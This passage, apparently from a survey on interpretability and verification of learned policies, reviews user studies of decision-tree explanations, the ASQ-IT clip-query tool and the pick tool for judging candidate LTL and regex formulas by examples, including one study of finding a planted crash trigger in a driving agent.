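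Researchers gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a tree and some game states, and asked them which action the tree would choose. Each person did this four times, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and trust in the tree. *ReShap* (2026) describes the same kind of test with 50 participants.

Following such a tree is much easier than validating a specification. On one path, the tree chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Anyone who can compare numbers can follow this path correctly without knowing what the features mean or that the game involves ghosts. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning.

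Answers in this test also count as correct when they match the tree, which may differ from the network. In another game, Road Runner, one of the trees chose the same action as its network in only 54.7% of states, so someone who read that tree perfectly would still be wrong about the network nearly half the time. Every participant had the tree, so the study can't show that it improved their understanding of the agent, although Qian and Zhao conclude that their method does improve understanding.

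A useful test of extracted properties would be to give some people the properties and others a few recorded runs, then ask both groups to predict what the original policy will do in new situations. A property such as "G not hole" would probably help people predict what the policy does next to a hole, but hardly anywhere else.

### Asking to see particular behaviour

Formulas can also help people who never see them. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets people search for video clips of an agent. The user chooses from menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a constraint on what happens in between. The system turns these choices into an LTL formula over finite traces, converts the formula into an automaton, and uses the automaton to find matching clips in a library of recorded runs. In a simulation of motorway driving, for example, a user can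 ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The menus for this simulation allow 30,000 different queries.

The designers tested whether people without training in logic could understand such queries. After about ten minutes of instruction, 40 people matched queries with video clips and with descriptions in words. There were six questions with four possible answers each. On four of the questions, about 90% of participants answered correctly, and on the other two they did better than chance. Nearly all the mistakes came from mixing up positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding the constraint, which is the part of the query that describes behaviour over time. Participants often ignored the constraint.

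A smaller study tested whether the system helps people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drives normally until it is in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and from then on tries to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault and guessed what triggered it. Eight then investigated with *ASQ-IT*, and the other five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an existing program that picks out important moments. An exact answer earned three points, and a partly correct one earned one or two.

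| System | Students | Average score before investigating | Average score after | Exact final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The students using ASQ-IT, who could ask for clips, improved, while those using HIGHLIGHTS did worse than when they started. Several of the HIGHLIGHTS students had the right idea at first but abandoned it because they couldn't find clips to test it. The groups are too small to prove much. If the systems were equally good, chance would give the ASQ-IT group at least this large a lead in exact answers about one time in three. The way the ASQ-IT students worked is more convincing than the scores. They looked for clips that should show the fault, then for similar clips in which it shouldn't appear, and six of the eight revised their first guess.

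This suggests that an extracted property can be a good starting point for questions. Someone who reads "G (pedestrian implies F brake)" could ask for clips that start with a pedestrian ahead of the car. If every clip also shows a marked crossing, the viewer may wonder whether the car is responding to the stripes rather than to the pedestrian.

But the system can only show what the policy has already done. One student tried to "challenge" the car by asking for a difficult lane change, and the experimenter had to explain that a query retrieves recordings and doesn't give the car a task. If the library has no recording of a pedestrian away from a crossing, users can't find out from a query whether the car would brake for one.

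### Choosing between formulas by judging examples

Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could find the revealing runs and show them to people, instead of leaving people to think of them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, have built and tested something similar. Their tool, called pick, is for people who ask a language model to turn a description into a formula and need to know whether the result is right. It works as follows:

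1. The language model, or another source, supplies several candidate formulas.
2. The program constructs examples that some of the candidates allow and others forbid.
3. The user accepts or rejects each example, or says they are unsure.
4. The program eliminates a candidate after two answers that contradict it, and continues until one candidate or none is left.

One of the LTL tasks describes a panel of lights where, whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later. The candidates include "red implies F blue" and "G (red implies F blue)". In one possible trace, all the lights are off at first, then red comes on alone for one step, then all the lights stay off. This trace satisfies the first formula, which lacks G ("always"), because red is off at the start, but it violates the second. A user who rejects the trace has voted against the wrong formula without having to know how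 the two differ.

The researchers tested the tool on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe permitted strings of text, and on rules about who may access which files or machines. Each of the three groups had 50 people. One group chose from a list of candidates, one judged examples with the list in view, and one judged examples without seeing it.

| Task | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
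|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to students' grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged examples scored higher than the list-only group in every case, and eight of the 14 differences were statistically significant. Also showing them the formulas made no significant difference. In the list-only group, even among the 13 people who regularly used regular expressions, nobody got both the words task and the dates task right.

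The high score for dates may come partly from a general tendency to reject too much. None of the candidates for that task was correct, so the right outcome was to eliminate them all. But in the access tasks, where one candidate was correct, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the list-only group to eliminate every candidate. Rejecting a correct formula is still a safer mistake than accepting a wrong one when no candidates remain, because the user at least knows that something has gone wrong.

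For LTL, 50 people with no assumed knowledge of the logic used a tool to do three tasks each and ended with the right formula in 56% of cases. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL scored 43% and 44% on the same tasks. This comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because the trained people had to write the formulas themselves, while the novices only had to eliminate wrong ones from a list that contained the right one. Only one of the three tasks showed a clear difference. The result is still encouraging because the novices never had to read a formula.

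Roy and Huang's program learns a formula by asking a teacher to judge separating traces, because they don't expect non-experts to be able to tell whether a formula captures what they want. Their simulated teacher labelled every trace correctly, while people using pick failed to reach the right formula in 44% of the LTL cases. Any method that relies on human answers has to tolerate errors, as pick does by requiring two answers against a candidate before rejecting it.

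Prasad and colleagues tested whether people can find the formula that matches a description. An extracted property raises two separate questions. A person can decide whether a run would be acceptable, but whether that run can happen depends only on the policy and its environment. A tool for judging policies would have to alternate between these questions. On the lake, it could compare "G not hole" with "F goal" and show the owner a run in which the robot moves back and forth between two cells until time runs out. If the owner rejects that run, the tool would check whether the policy can produce it. None of these studies tested such a tool or used a temporal property extracted from a trained policy.

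The procedure would also require examples that are easy to judge. A trace of three lights fits on one line, but a run of a car may last thousands of steps and involve dozens of other vehicles. The program also searches only for examples on which the candidates disagree, so it would not look for problems that none of them mentions. For the controller that kept a pole upright while its cart sped away, candidates about the pole's angle would produce examples that test only the angle. The owner would learn that the cart was speeding away only by happening to notice it in a recording.
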